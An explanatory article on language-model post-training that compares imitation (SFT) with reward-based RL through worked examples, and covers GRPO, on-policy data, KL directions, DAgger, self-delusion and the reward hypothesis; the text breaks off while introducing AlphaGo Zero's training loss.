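# Learning from reward and learning from imitation in language model post-training, and the role of on-policy data

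## How imitation and reward change a language model

Post-training is the further training developers give a language model after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns language and facts by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues documents. It may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" because lists of questions are common on the web. After post-training, it answers that the capital is Paris. This example comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training.

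Developers train with two main signals, demonstrations and rewards. Demonstrations are example answers from people or from another model. In imitation, training raises the probability that the model gives to each demonstration, usually through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The reward may come from people, from a second model fitted to people's preferences, or from a verifier, a procedure such as a unit test or an answer check that judges whether an output is correct.

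Almost every full post-training recipe uses both imitation and reward. According to Lambert, the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT began with about 10,000 demonstrations and ended with RL on about 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an openly documented 2024 model, used about a million demonstrations, about a million pairs of better and worse answers, and then RL on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The dispute is therefore over which signal is essential, and whether the choice of signal matters less than whether the training text comes from the model itself or from someone else.

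### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and in the formulas below $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens written before step $t$. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and appending that token gives the next state. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that assigns each action a probability in each state. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy. If the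 model can call tools, for example to run a program, the results are also added to the state, although the model did not choose those tokens.

RL on a language model differs from textbook RL in that the policy starts from a capable pretrained model rather than from random behaviour, and the reward usually arrives once, for the finished answer. Many implementations therefore treat the whole answer as a single action and give every token in it the same credit.

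A small example helps compare the two signals. Suppose the prompt asks for a prime number between 10 and 15, and the model answers in one token. It has four candidates: A (12, wrong) with probability 0.50, B (11, right) with 0.30, C (13, right) with 0.15, and D (14, wrong) with 0.05. A demonstrator given the same prompt always gives C.

### The imitation signal

SFT minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

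$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. A demonstrated token adds nothing to the loss if the model already gives it probability 1, and adds more as that probability approaches 0. In the example, the loss is $-\log 0.15$, about 1.90. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that training on this loss resembles behaviour cloning, an older method that trains a controller to copy an expert's actions without any reward.

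Training changes the probabilities through the logits, the raw scores $z_i$ that the network outputs for each candidate token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, $\pi_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The negative gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is 1 minus the token's current probability for the demonstrated token, and minus the token's current probability for every other token. A positive value means that raising the logit lowers the loss. With C as the demonstrated token, the values are A −0.50, B −0.30, C +0.85 and D −0.05.

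Imitation pushes B down even though B is correct, because the loss depends only on what the demonstrator wrote. B is pushed down six times as hard as the wrong answer D because the model gave it six times the probability. If half the demonstrations gave B and half gave C, the push on B would instead be 0.50 − 0.30, or +0.20. The harm to B therefore comes from the narrow coverage of the demonstrations, which is common (most datasets have one answer per prompt) but not inherent to imitation.

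### The reward signal

RL maximises the average reward of the model's own answers:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ now supplies only prompts, $y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ means that the current model samples the answer, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The weights $\theta$ appear only in the distribution that produces the answers, so there is no formula for the reward to differentiate. The way round this is an identity, $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which yields the policy gradient:

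$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

The method samples an answer, computes the direction that would make it more probable, and moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the answer's reward. Lambert's derivation shows that the probabilities of the prompt and of any tool's response drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. Training on the results from a compiler or website therefore doesn't require a mathematical model of either one.

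With reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward in the example is 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45. The expected push on each logit is the answer's probability times its reward minus that average. For B, that is 0.30 × (1 − 0.45) = +0.165.

| Answer | Probability | Correct | Push from imitation | Expected push from reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | no | −0.50 | −0.225 |
| B | 0.30 | yes | −0.30 | +0.165 |
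| C | 0.15 | yes | +0.85 | +0.0825 |
| D | 0.05 | no | −0.05 | −0.0225 |

Reward raises both right answers and lowers both wrong ones. It also pushes B twice as hard as C, only because the model samples B twice as often. The imitation push is larger. Adding each column to the logits once raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.45 to 0.62 under imitation and to 0.54 under reward. The step sizes are arbitrary, so this comparison is only suggestive. B ends at 0.24 under imitation and 0.37 under reward.

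Now suppose C had started at probability zero. Its expected push from reward would be zero, because the model would never write C and no verifier would ever score it. The push from imitation would be +1, the largest possible. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, but a probability of one in a billion has the same effect in any realistic training run. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells a training service, describes a model that has never seen a firm's internal documents. The relevant tokens start at a probability of effectively zero, so the company uses SFT to raise their probability before training on the model's own outputs.

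Jiang and colleagues make the contrast with RL exact by writing SFT as a policy gradient. SFT equals RL with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for reproducing the demonstration and 0 for anything else. In the example, C gets a reward of 1/0.15, or about 6.7, while A and B both get 0. If the model had given C a probability of 0.01, the implied reward would have been 100. Imitation therefore pushes the model hardest toward the demonstrations it is least likely to produce, which helps when the model lacks the answer but can do damage when it already has a good one of its own.

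### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The figures for reward are averages over many samples, and single samples are much noisier. Suppose the model samples B. With the average reward of 0.45 as the baseline, that sample raises B's logit by 0.385 and lowers C's by 0.0825, because raising one probability lowers the others. C's logit still rises on average over many samples.

Subtracting a baseline such as that 0.45 leaves the expected gradient unchanged and cuts the noise. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard RL algorithm for language models, obtains its baseline from a second network, often about as large as the policy, that predicts the reward still to come at each token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with a simple comparison in Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the model writes $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and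 each answer receives an advantage, its score relative to the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If a group of 20 answers happens to match the model's probabilities, it contains ten A, six B, three C and one D. The mean reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.497, so every right answer has an advantage of +1.11 and every wrong one −0.90. Averaged over the group, the pushes on the logits are about twice those in the table's last column. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. In this example, that happens about 13% of the time with groups of four, and almost never with groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*.

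The full objective adds two brakes:

$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}\right]$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the length of answer $i$, and the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the current weights give to a token, divided by the probability it had when the model sampled it. Once that ratio has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, clipping removes any gain from moving it further. The last term, with strength $\beta$, penalises drift from a reference model, usually the one SFT produced. Lambert reports that many recent reasoning recipes omit this penalty.

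Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving more weight to very easy and very hard prompts. If one answer in 64 is right, its advantage is about 7.9, compared with 1 for a right answer when half the group is right. Some later variants drop the division to avoid this, but Lambert points out that a hard prompt with one lucky success may be exactly the kind worth learning from.

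### On-policy and off-policy data

On-policy data are outputs sampled from the current version of the model in training. Off-policy data come from any other source, such as people, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. Zhao and colleagues separate this distinction from whether training is offline, with a fixed dataset, or online, with a dataset that keeps growing. For example, a team that trains a model each week on new answers from human writers is training online but off-policy.

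Training data can be on-policy or off-policy whether a model learns by imitation or from reward. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model writes many answers, a verifier discards the wrong ones, and SFT trains the model on the rest. Answers generated before training become off-policy as soon as the weights change, so keeping the data on-policy requires generating new answers with the current model throughout training. *DeepSeekMath* compared the off-policy and on-policy versions of this method on a model with 1.3 billion weights. They performed similarly early on, when the trained model's answers were still much like the starting model's, but the on-policy version did clearly better later. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, usually takes its pairs from a fixed, off-policy set.

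Even RL is only approximately on-policy. According to Lambert, developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch of rollouts, and only the first uses current data. Large systems also generate text on some machines while others update the weights, so the samples come from older weights. The generation and training software can also assign slightly different probabilities to the same token under identical weights. Developers use ratios like $\rho$ to correct for these mismatches.

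### Two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is an average over $P$, so the order of the two distributions matters. The divergence from the demonstrator, which always chooses C, to the model in the example is $\log(1/0.15)$, or 1.90. In the opposite order it is infinite, because the model gives half its probability to A, which the demonstrator never chooses. Forward KL puts the target distribution first, and reverse KL puts the model first.

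SFT minimises the forward KL. Its loss is averaged over text from the demonstrator, so it equals the forward KL plus the demonstrator's entropy (the randomness in the demonstrator's own answers). Training cannot change that entropy, so minimising the loss is the same as minimising the forward KL.

For RL the result needs the drift penalty. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, give a short proof. Write the regularised objective as $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the model before RL. The policy that maximises it is

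$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this back turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Only the KL term depends on the weights, so maximising the objective minimises the reverse KL to $\pi^*$. The model comes first in the divergence because its own samples supply the average.

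The two procedures also have different targets, which the phrase "forward versus reverse" tends to obscure. SFT trains the model toward the demonstrator, who always answers C, while KL-regularised RL trains it toward a reweighted version of the starting model. With $\beta = 1$, this version gives A a probability of 0.28, B 0.46, C 0.23 and D 0.03. With $\beta = 0.1$, A and D fall to almost zero, and B and C rise to 0.67 and 0.33. At every $\beta$ above zero, B remains twice as probable as C, as in the starting model, and an answer that began with zero probability stays at zero. Without the KL penalty, any split of the probability between B and C earns full reward, and the plain policy gradient widens B's lead.

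The direction of the KL divergence itself matters when a model cannot match its target exactly. Forward KL heavily penalizes a model for giving little probability to outputs the target often produces, so the model tends to spread its probability across all of them (mode covering). Reverse KL penalizes a model for producing outputs the target rarely produces, but hardly at all for omitting outputs the target does produce, so the model can settle on one good kind of answer (mode seeking). These tendencies disappear in a model with four free logits, which can fit either target perfectly, but a network that shares its weights across millions of prompts has to trade off its fit on some prompts against its fit on others.

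### Source and signal

Finally, imitation and reward differ in how much feedback each answer carries. A 1,000-token demonstration gives the model 1,000 targets, while a right-or-wrong reward on an answer of the same length gives at most one bit and doesn't show where a mistake occurred. Thinking Machines compares RL to playing chess without a coach and learning only the result, and imitating a stronger model to watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice seldom reaches. Intermediate designs score parts of the model's own answer. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a reward for each reasoning step, and in on-policy distillation a teacher model scores every token the student writes.

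| Method | Source of the text | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | External: people or another model | Every token |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, fixed set | Own, from before training (off-policy) | Once per answer, to keep or discard it; then every token of the kept answers |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, refreshed | Own, current | Once per answer, to keep or discard it; then every token of the kept answers |
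| DPO | Usually a fixed set, external or from an earlier version of the model | Once per pair of answers |
| PPO | Own, current | Usually once per answer, which a second network spreads over the tokens |
| GRPO | Own, current | Once per answer, relative to the group |
| On-policy distillation | Own, current | Every token |

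## What both sides accept: a model's outputs change what it sees next

Supervised learning usually assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they all come from the same source and the learner's predictions don't affect which example comes next. This is reasonable for an image classifier, since labeling a cat as a dog doesn't change the next photograph it receives. Advocates of reward and advocates of imitation both accept that the assumption fails for a language model writing an answer, because each token the model chooses becomes part of the text it reads before choosing the next. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) made the same point about any system that learns to act by copying, noting that the learned policy influences the inputs on which it will later be tested.

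### The distribution of visited states

The usual notation comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let $d_\pi^t$ be the distribution of states at step $t$ when the policy $\pi$ has chosen every earlier action. Each step produces the next distribution:

$$d_\pi^{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s}\sum_{a} d_\pi^{t}(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

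Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Averaging over the $T$ steps of a task gives $d_\pi$, the distribution of states the policy visits. Because $\pi$ appears on the right-hand side, a change to the weights alters both how the model acts in a state and how often it reaches that state.

Suppose a programmer who demonstrates bug fixes always runs the tests before editing the code. A model trained on the demonstrations runs the tests first 80% of the time and edits immediately the other 20%. Its second action differs from what the programmer would do 5% of the time if it has test results, and 60% of the time if it has already edited without them, a state that never occurs in the demonstrations. Its second-step error rate is therefore 5% on the demonstrations, but 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60%, or 16%, on its own runs. If more training makes the model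 run the tests first 90% of the time, the error rate on its own runs drops to 10.5%, even though the model acts exactly as before in both second-step states.

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the first kind of error, and users experience the second. With $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy and $\ell(s,\pi)$ for the disagreement between learner and expert in state $s$, the two objectives are:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_E}}[\ell(s,\pi)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

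The second is harder to minimise. $P$ is usually unknown, so a developer has to run the policy to sample the states it visits, and the sample goes out of date when the policy changes.

### Tokens and tool results

A language model's outputs affect its later inputs at two scales. Within a single answer, the only effect of choosing a token is to add it to the text, so the outside world plays no part in any drift away from the demonstrations.

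Ross and colleagues tested a simple version of this inner loop on handwriting recognition. A classifier read about 6,600 handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at each letter as an input for the next. Without that input, it identified 82% of characters correctly. When training always supplied the correct previous letter, as SFT does with tokens, accuracy rose to 83.6%. With DAgger, which trains on the classifier's own earlier guesses, it reached 85.5%. The gain is modest, but the previous guess accounted for only 26 of the classifier's 154 input features, whereas in a long answer from a language model, most of the context may be the model's own output.

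In the outer loop, the model uses tools, and their results become part of the state. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that an agent's state must also include any memory it can read. $P$ now describes how a compiler, a website or a file system responds, and the developer generally can't calculate the next state without running the action. The two loops are nested, so one wrong token in a file path can send a command to the wrong folder, and every later token then depends on what the command found there. A similar loop can run over weeks or months through users' feedback and the data used to train later models.

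### How each tradition reached the premise

The definition of reinforcement learning includes this loop. *Reinforcement Learning*, by Barto, describes an agent that receives a representation of the current state, takes an action, and one step later receives a reward and a new state. Richard Sutton, Barto's co-author on the field's standard textbook, described the same loop as a lifelong stream of sensation, action and reward in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview with Patel. In his account, an agent's knowledge consists of predictions about the stream, such as what will follow a certain action. The agent can test these predictions by acting and comparing the results. Sutton stressed that most of this learning comes from seeing what happens, and only a small part from the reward.

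The policy gradient in the previous section is an average over answers the current model wrote, so an RL algorithm that uses it automatically trains on the states the model visits.

When a learner trained by imitation makes one mistake, it may enter a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell made this the central problem of imitation learning and proposed two remedies. Forward training fits a separate policy for each step, using the states that the policies for the earlier steps produce. A task with 1,000 steps then requires 1,000 policies, trained in order. SMILe starts from the expert's policy and gradually replaces it with a random mixture of learned policies, so at any step one of the weaker policies may choose the action.

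### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, needs only one policy at a time and one growing dataset. It does require an expert, either a person or a program, who remains available during training. In its basic form, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer records every state along with the expert's action.
2. The developer trains a policy on these pairs by ordinary supervised learning.
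3. The trained policy performs the task itself, so its own actions, including its mistakes, determine which states it reaches.
4. The expert states what they would have done in each of those states. These answers become training labels and don't alter the run.
5. The developer adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
6. After repeating steps 3 to 5 for a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

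In the bug-fixing example, the first trained model edits without test results in one run out of five. The programmer looks at the half-edited code and answers "run the tests now". No demonstration could have paired that code with that answer, because the programmer never edits without test results.

DAgger avoids the difficulty of a moving state distribution by holding it still within each round. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) presents the method as a repeated game. In round $n$ the learner puts forward a policy $\pi_n$, and the environment responds with a loss function:

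$$F_n(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_n},\ a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\left[\ell(a,\pi_E(s))\right]$$

The states come from $\pi_n$, which has already run, so they stay fixed while the developer searches for a better $\pi$, and each round is an ordinary supervised problem. DAgger fits the next policy to the data from all rounds so far, which keeps examples of how to recover from mistakes the learner no longer makes. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds and some conditions on the loss, at least one policy in the sequence does nearly as well on its own states as the best single policy does on all the states collected. This guarantee is of little use if no available policy can match the expert in those states, or if even the expert can't recover from the learner's mistakes.

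DAgger was tested on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a human expert demonstrated steering around a track floating in space, which the kart can fall off. A linear controller learned to set the steering five times a second from a shrunken image of the screen. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. More expert laps did not improve the controller trained only on demonstrations, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover from a mistake. After 20 rounds, SMILe still fell about twice per lap. DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

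In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate the future exactly. A controller trained on the planner's play often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the planner always jumped from a distance and so never demonstrated how to escape. With DAgger, the controller reached that position during training, the planner labelled it with the action it would take, and the controller learned to get free. The best version of DAgger let the planner take some of the actions in early rounds, which freed Mario when he was stuck and produced more varied states. That version travelled 3,030 units on average in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, so it was still far from solving the game. The learners were small and linear, so the results are weak evidence of the effect's size in a modern network. But the comparison used equal numbers of examples, so DAgger's advantage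 came from which states the expert had labelled.

On-policy distillation applies steps 3 to 5 to language models, with a teacher model as the expert. Song and Zheng describe a student that makes an error halfway through a mathematical solution. The teacher's solution no longer fits what the student has written, so the teacher has to judge the next token from the student's text. Even a strong teacher can mislead the student at this point, since it may have little experience of continuing from such an error. Song and Zheng also note that rescoring old student answers with a teacher updates the labels but leaves the states out of date. Many of the states in DAgger's dataset are also out of date by the later rounds.

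Later theorists accept that this loop exists but dispute how much damage it does. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue that copying fixed demonstrations suffers less over long tasks than earlier bounds implied. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that it can suffer far more in physical control.

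### When a copy treats its own action as evidence

The Mario planner could read the game's full internal state, but the learner saw only features of the screen. Differences like this create another problem, which remains even when a learner predicts the expert perfectly. The DeepMind report *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this problem self-delusion.

In their simplest case, a prize is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The expert knows where it is and always names the correct side. The copy has seen many recordings of the expert, but nothing in its context reveals the location. It predicts the expert as well as its context allows, giving each side a probability of 0.5 before the expert answers. Once the expert has said "left", it gives a probability of 1.0 to the prize being there.

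Now the copy has to choose, and it outputs "left" at random. Its context contains the word "left", just as it would if the expert had spoken, so the model makes the same inference:

$$P(\text{prize left}\mid\text{"left"}) = \frac{1\times 0.5}{1\times 0.5 + 0\times 0.5} = 1.0$$

The warranted probability is still 0.5. If the copy had output "right", it would have become just as certain that right was correct. If the expert named the correct side only 80% of the time, the copy would assign a probability of 0.8 to whichever side it had output, which is still too high.

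The expert's word was evidence because the location of the prize caused it. The copy's word came from a random draw that the location did not affect. In causal inference, the expert's word is an observation and the copy's own word is an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$. With $\theta$ for the hidden fact, $a$ for the action and $o$ for what happens next, the two calculations are:

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a) \qquad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

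They differ by the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that the expert would take this action if $\theta$ were true. Without this factor, the belief stays at 0.5 until the copy looks. If it finds no prize on the left, the belief that the prize is on the right correctly becomes 1.0.

Such a clear result would expose almost any false belief, but noisier results may not. Ortega and colleagues built a game with five slot machines, where one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The copy doesn't know which is best. The table shows the probability the copy should give to machine 3 being the best, and the probability it gives if it treats its own play as an observation.

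| Stage | Own play treated as an observation | Own play treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After choosing machine 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| If it then pays nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| If it then pays out | 0.82 | 0.43 |

Choosing machine 3 multiplies the odds in its favour by six, and a failure only divides them by three, so the copy becomes more confident in a machine after losing on it. Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. The version that treated plays as observations settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs. In one of those two, it played machine 3 in 19 rounds and won 5 times. The version that treated plays as interventions settled on the best machine in all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic in the table does not depend on them. The copy also used the exact probabilities of the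 game, so poor training can't explain the failure.

For a language model, the hidden fact may be anything a writer knew and the model doesn't. People who state an exact date have often looked it up. When a model guesses a date, the guess becomes part of its context, and a pure predictor would continue as if the writer had looked the date up. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected the order to tacos. They did not measure the effect in a real language model. They expect it to be negligible when the context already reveals the hidden fact, as when the menu is in the prompt, and large when the context is ambiguous.

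An expert's corrections can repair the error. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the copy acts, and then an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what they would have done. The training loss depends on the probability the copy gave to the expert's action, but the run continues from the copy's own action. In 100 recordings of the expert saying "left", the prize was on the left every time. If the copy instead says "left" at random in 100 rounds, the expert will answer "left" in about 50 and "right" in the rest, so the copy learns that its own "left" is not evidence of where the prize is.

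The copy can learn the same lesson from observed consequences. If it trains to predict what it finds after its own choices, it finds the prize in about half of those 100 rounds. Combining such evidence with knowledge of how the expert would act in each case gives Thompson sampling, a method long familiar in RL. The copy draws a guess about the hidden fact from its current beliefs, then acts as the expert would if the guess were true.

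The correction procedure is close to DAgger but fixes a different fault. DAgger supplies labels in unfamiliar states, and its advantage shrinks as the copy gets better at predicting the expert. The delusion, however, remains no matter how large the model or the set of demonstrations is. A fixed set of recordings generally can't supply the missing corrections. If the copy outputs "left" where the recorded expert said "right", the recording doesn't show what would have happened next, and a recording that begins with "left" probably comes from a round with the prize on the other side. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from recordings alone.

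### Where agreement stops

The copy can infer where the prize is from an empty space on the left, but not that the aim was to find it. A learner needs another source of information about which actions were good. In DAgger and in counterfactual teaching, a good action is the one the expert would have taken in the learner's position. Sutton asked Patel, "What makes an action a good action to take?", and answered that a good action is the one that gets reward.

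Both signals were available in the kart experiment. Ross and colleagues trained their controllers on the human's steering in every frame and counted falls only to evaluate the finished controllers. An RL learner on the same track could have trained on the falls without seeing how the human steered.

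## The case for reward as the basis

Sutton bases his case for reward on standards that don't depend on what a person would have done, such as whether a kart falls off the track. In his interview with Patel, he argued that a model trained only to copy people has no goal and no ground truth, meaning no fact outside the training text that makes one answer right and another wrong. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token is a goal, Sutton disagreed because a model that predicts a token does nothing to influence it.

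Suppose the demonstrator in the prime number example had written 12 by mistake. SFT would have made the model more likely to answer 12, because the SFT loss doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. A verifier would have given that answer a reward of 0.

Patel then offered a compromise: imitation gives the model a good prior (a reasonable set of starting beliefs), and reward improves on it. Sutton rejected this too, because a prior has to be about something. The model gives 11 a probability of 0.30. Under imitation, that number estimates how often a person would write 11, while under reward it is an initial estimate of whether 11 is correct, which later checks can confirm or overturn. But this objection counts more against stopping at imitation than against starting there, because once a developer adds a verifier, the copied probabilities can serve as beliefs about which answer is correct.

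Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human text that could still improve a strong model, and that new theorems and discoveries are not in that text anyway. They say that progress from human data is slowing, but they don't measure the slowdown. They propose training on experience instead, meaning data that an agent generates by acting, which gets more useful as the agent improves. For example, AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language, started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

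### What taking reward as basic commits one to

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues point out that if both this hypothesis and McCarthy's definition of intelligence are right, solving RL would be enough to build AI. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and all its abilities serve the maximisation of reward. They reasoned that even a simple goal can demand many skills in a complicated world. For example, a program rewarded only for a company's profit would have to learn about customers, prices and law.

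The 2021 proposal remains a conjecture, but Bowling and colleagues have proved exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. A reward computed from the latest step alone can represent those preferences if and only if five conditions hold.

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
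|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two outcomes compare as better, worse or equally good | Serving both justice and mercy, with no way to rank them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | A preference for A over B survives mixing each with the same chance of C | A limit on average cost |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | A rule that no gain justifies any risk of a death |
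| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor between 0 and 1 | Consistent spelling, if the reward depends only on the latest word |

When all five hold, the value $u$ of a history follows a simple rule:

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t$ is the first step, $h$ is everything after it, $r(t)$ is the reward for that step, and $\gamma(t)$ is the discount on what follows.

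The independence condition rules out some ordinary goals. Suppose a coding agent should fix as many bugs as possible while spending at most $10 per task on average. Plan A fixes one bug for $10, plan B fixes three for $14, and plan C fixes none for $2. A is better than B because B exceeds the limit. Suppose instead that the agent tosses a coin on each task to choose either between A and C or between B and C. The mixture with A averages 0.5 bugs for $6, and the mixture with B averages 1.5 bugs for $8. Both stay within the limit, so the mixture with B is better. No single reward can reproduce this reversal, because any reward that ranks A above B also ranks the mixture with A above the mixture with B. A developer who wants the most helpful model whose average harm stays below a fixed limit has the same problem.

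The last condition matters less for language models. An essay may use British or American spelling but not both, so "favour" is better than "favor" after "colour" and worse after "color". A factor between 0 and 1 can shrink a difference but can't reverse it, so it can't represent this preference. Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that rewards based only on the current state and action cannot express some tasks. In most language model training, the reward depends on the whole answer, so it can take consistent spelling into account.

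All this concerns whether a suitable reward exists. Writing it down is a separate problem, and so is finding the behaviour that maximises it.

### Exploration

An RL learner has to discover which actions earn reward. Suppose a model can solve a type of equation in two ways. It currently favours a method that works 40% of the time and has never tried the other, which works 70% of the time. If it always used the method it favours, it would stay at 40%. Exploration means trying actions that the learner does not yet favour, to find out how good they are.

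Language model training gets most of its exploration from random sampling. The model draws each token according to its probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one, so repeated attempts at the same prompt can differ. GRPO learns from a prompt only when the group of attempts includes both right and wrong answers. If each answer is right with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains both kinds is $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$.

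| Chance that one answer is right | Chance of a mixed group of 8 | Chance of a mixed group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 47% |

If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only about one in 16 groups of 64 attempts will contain a success and so provide any training signal. Problems are useful for training when the model solves them sometimes but not always, so developers need harder ones as it improves.

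Reward may also come long after the action that earned it. Patel gave the example of someone who founds a company and gets paid ten years later. Sutton's answer was temporal difference learning, in which the agent learns a value function, a running prediction of the eventual outcome. If a chess program's estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 70% when it captures a piece, that rise immediately reinforces the capture. PPO's second network makes this kind of prediction.

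### AlphaGo Zero

The cleanest evidence for learning from reward alone comes from the board game Go. Earlier versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo first trained on thousands of human games (DeepMind, 2017), but AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and trained only on games against itself.

For each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. The search favoured moves that had scored well so far, and it added a bonus for moves it had rarely tried, which built exploration into every turn. The network then trained on this loss:

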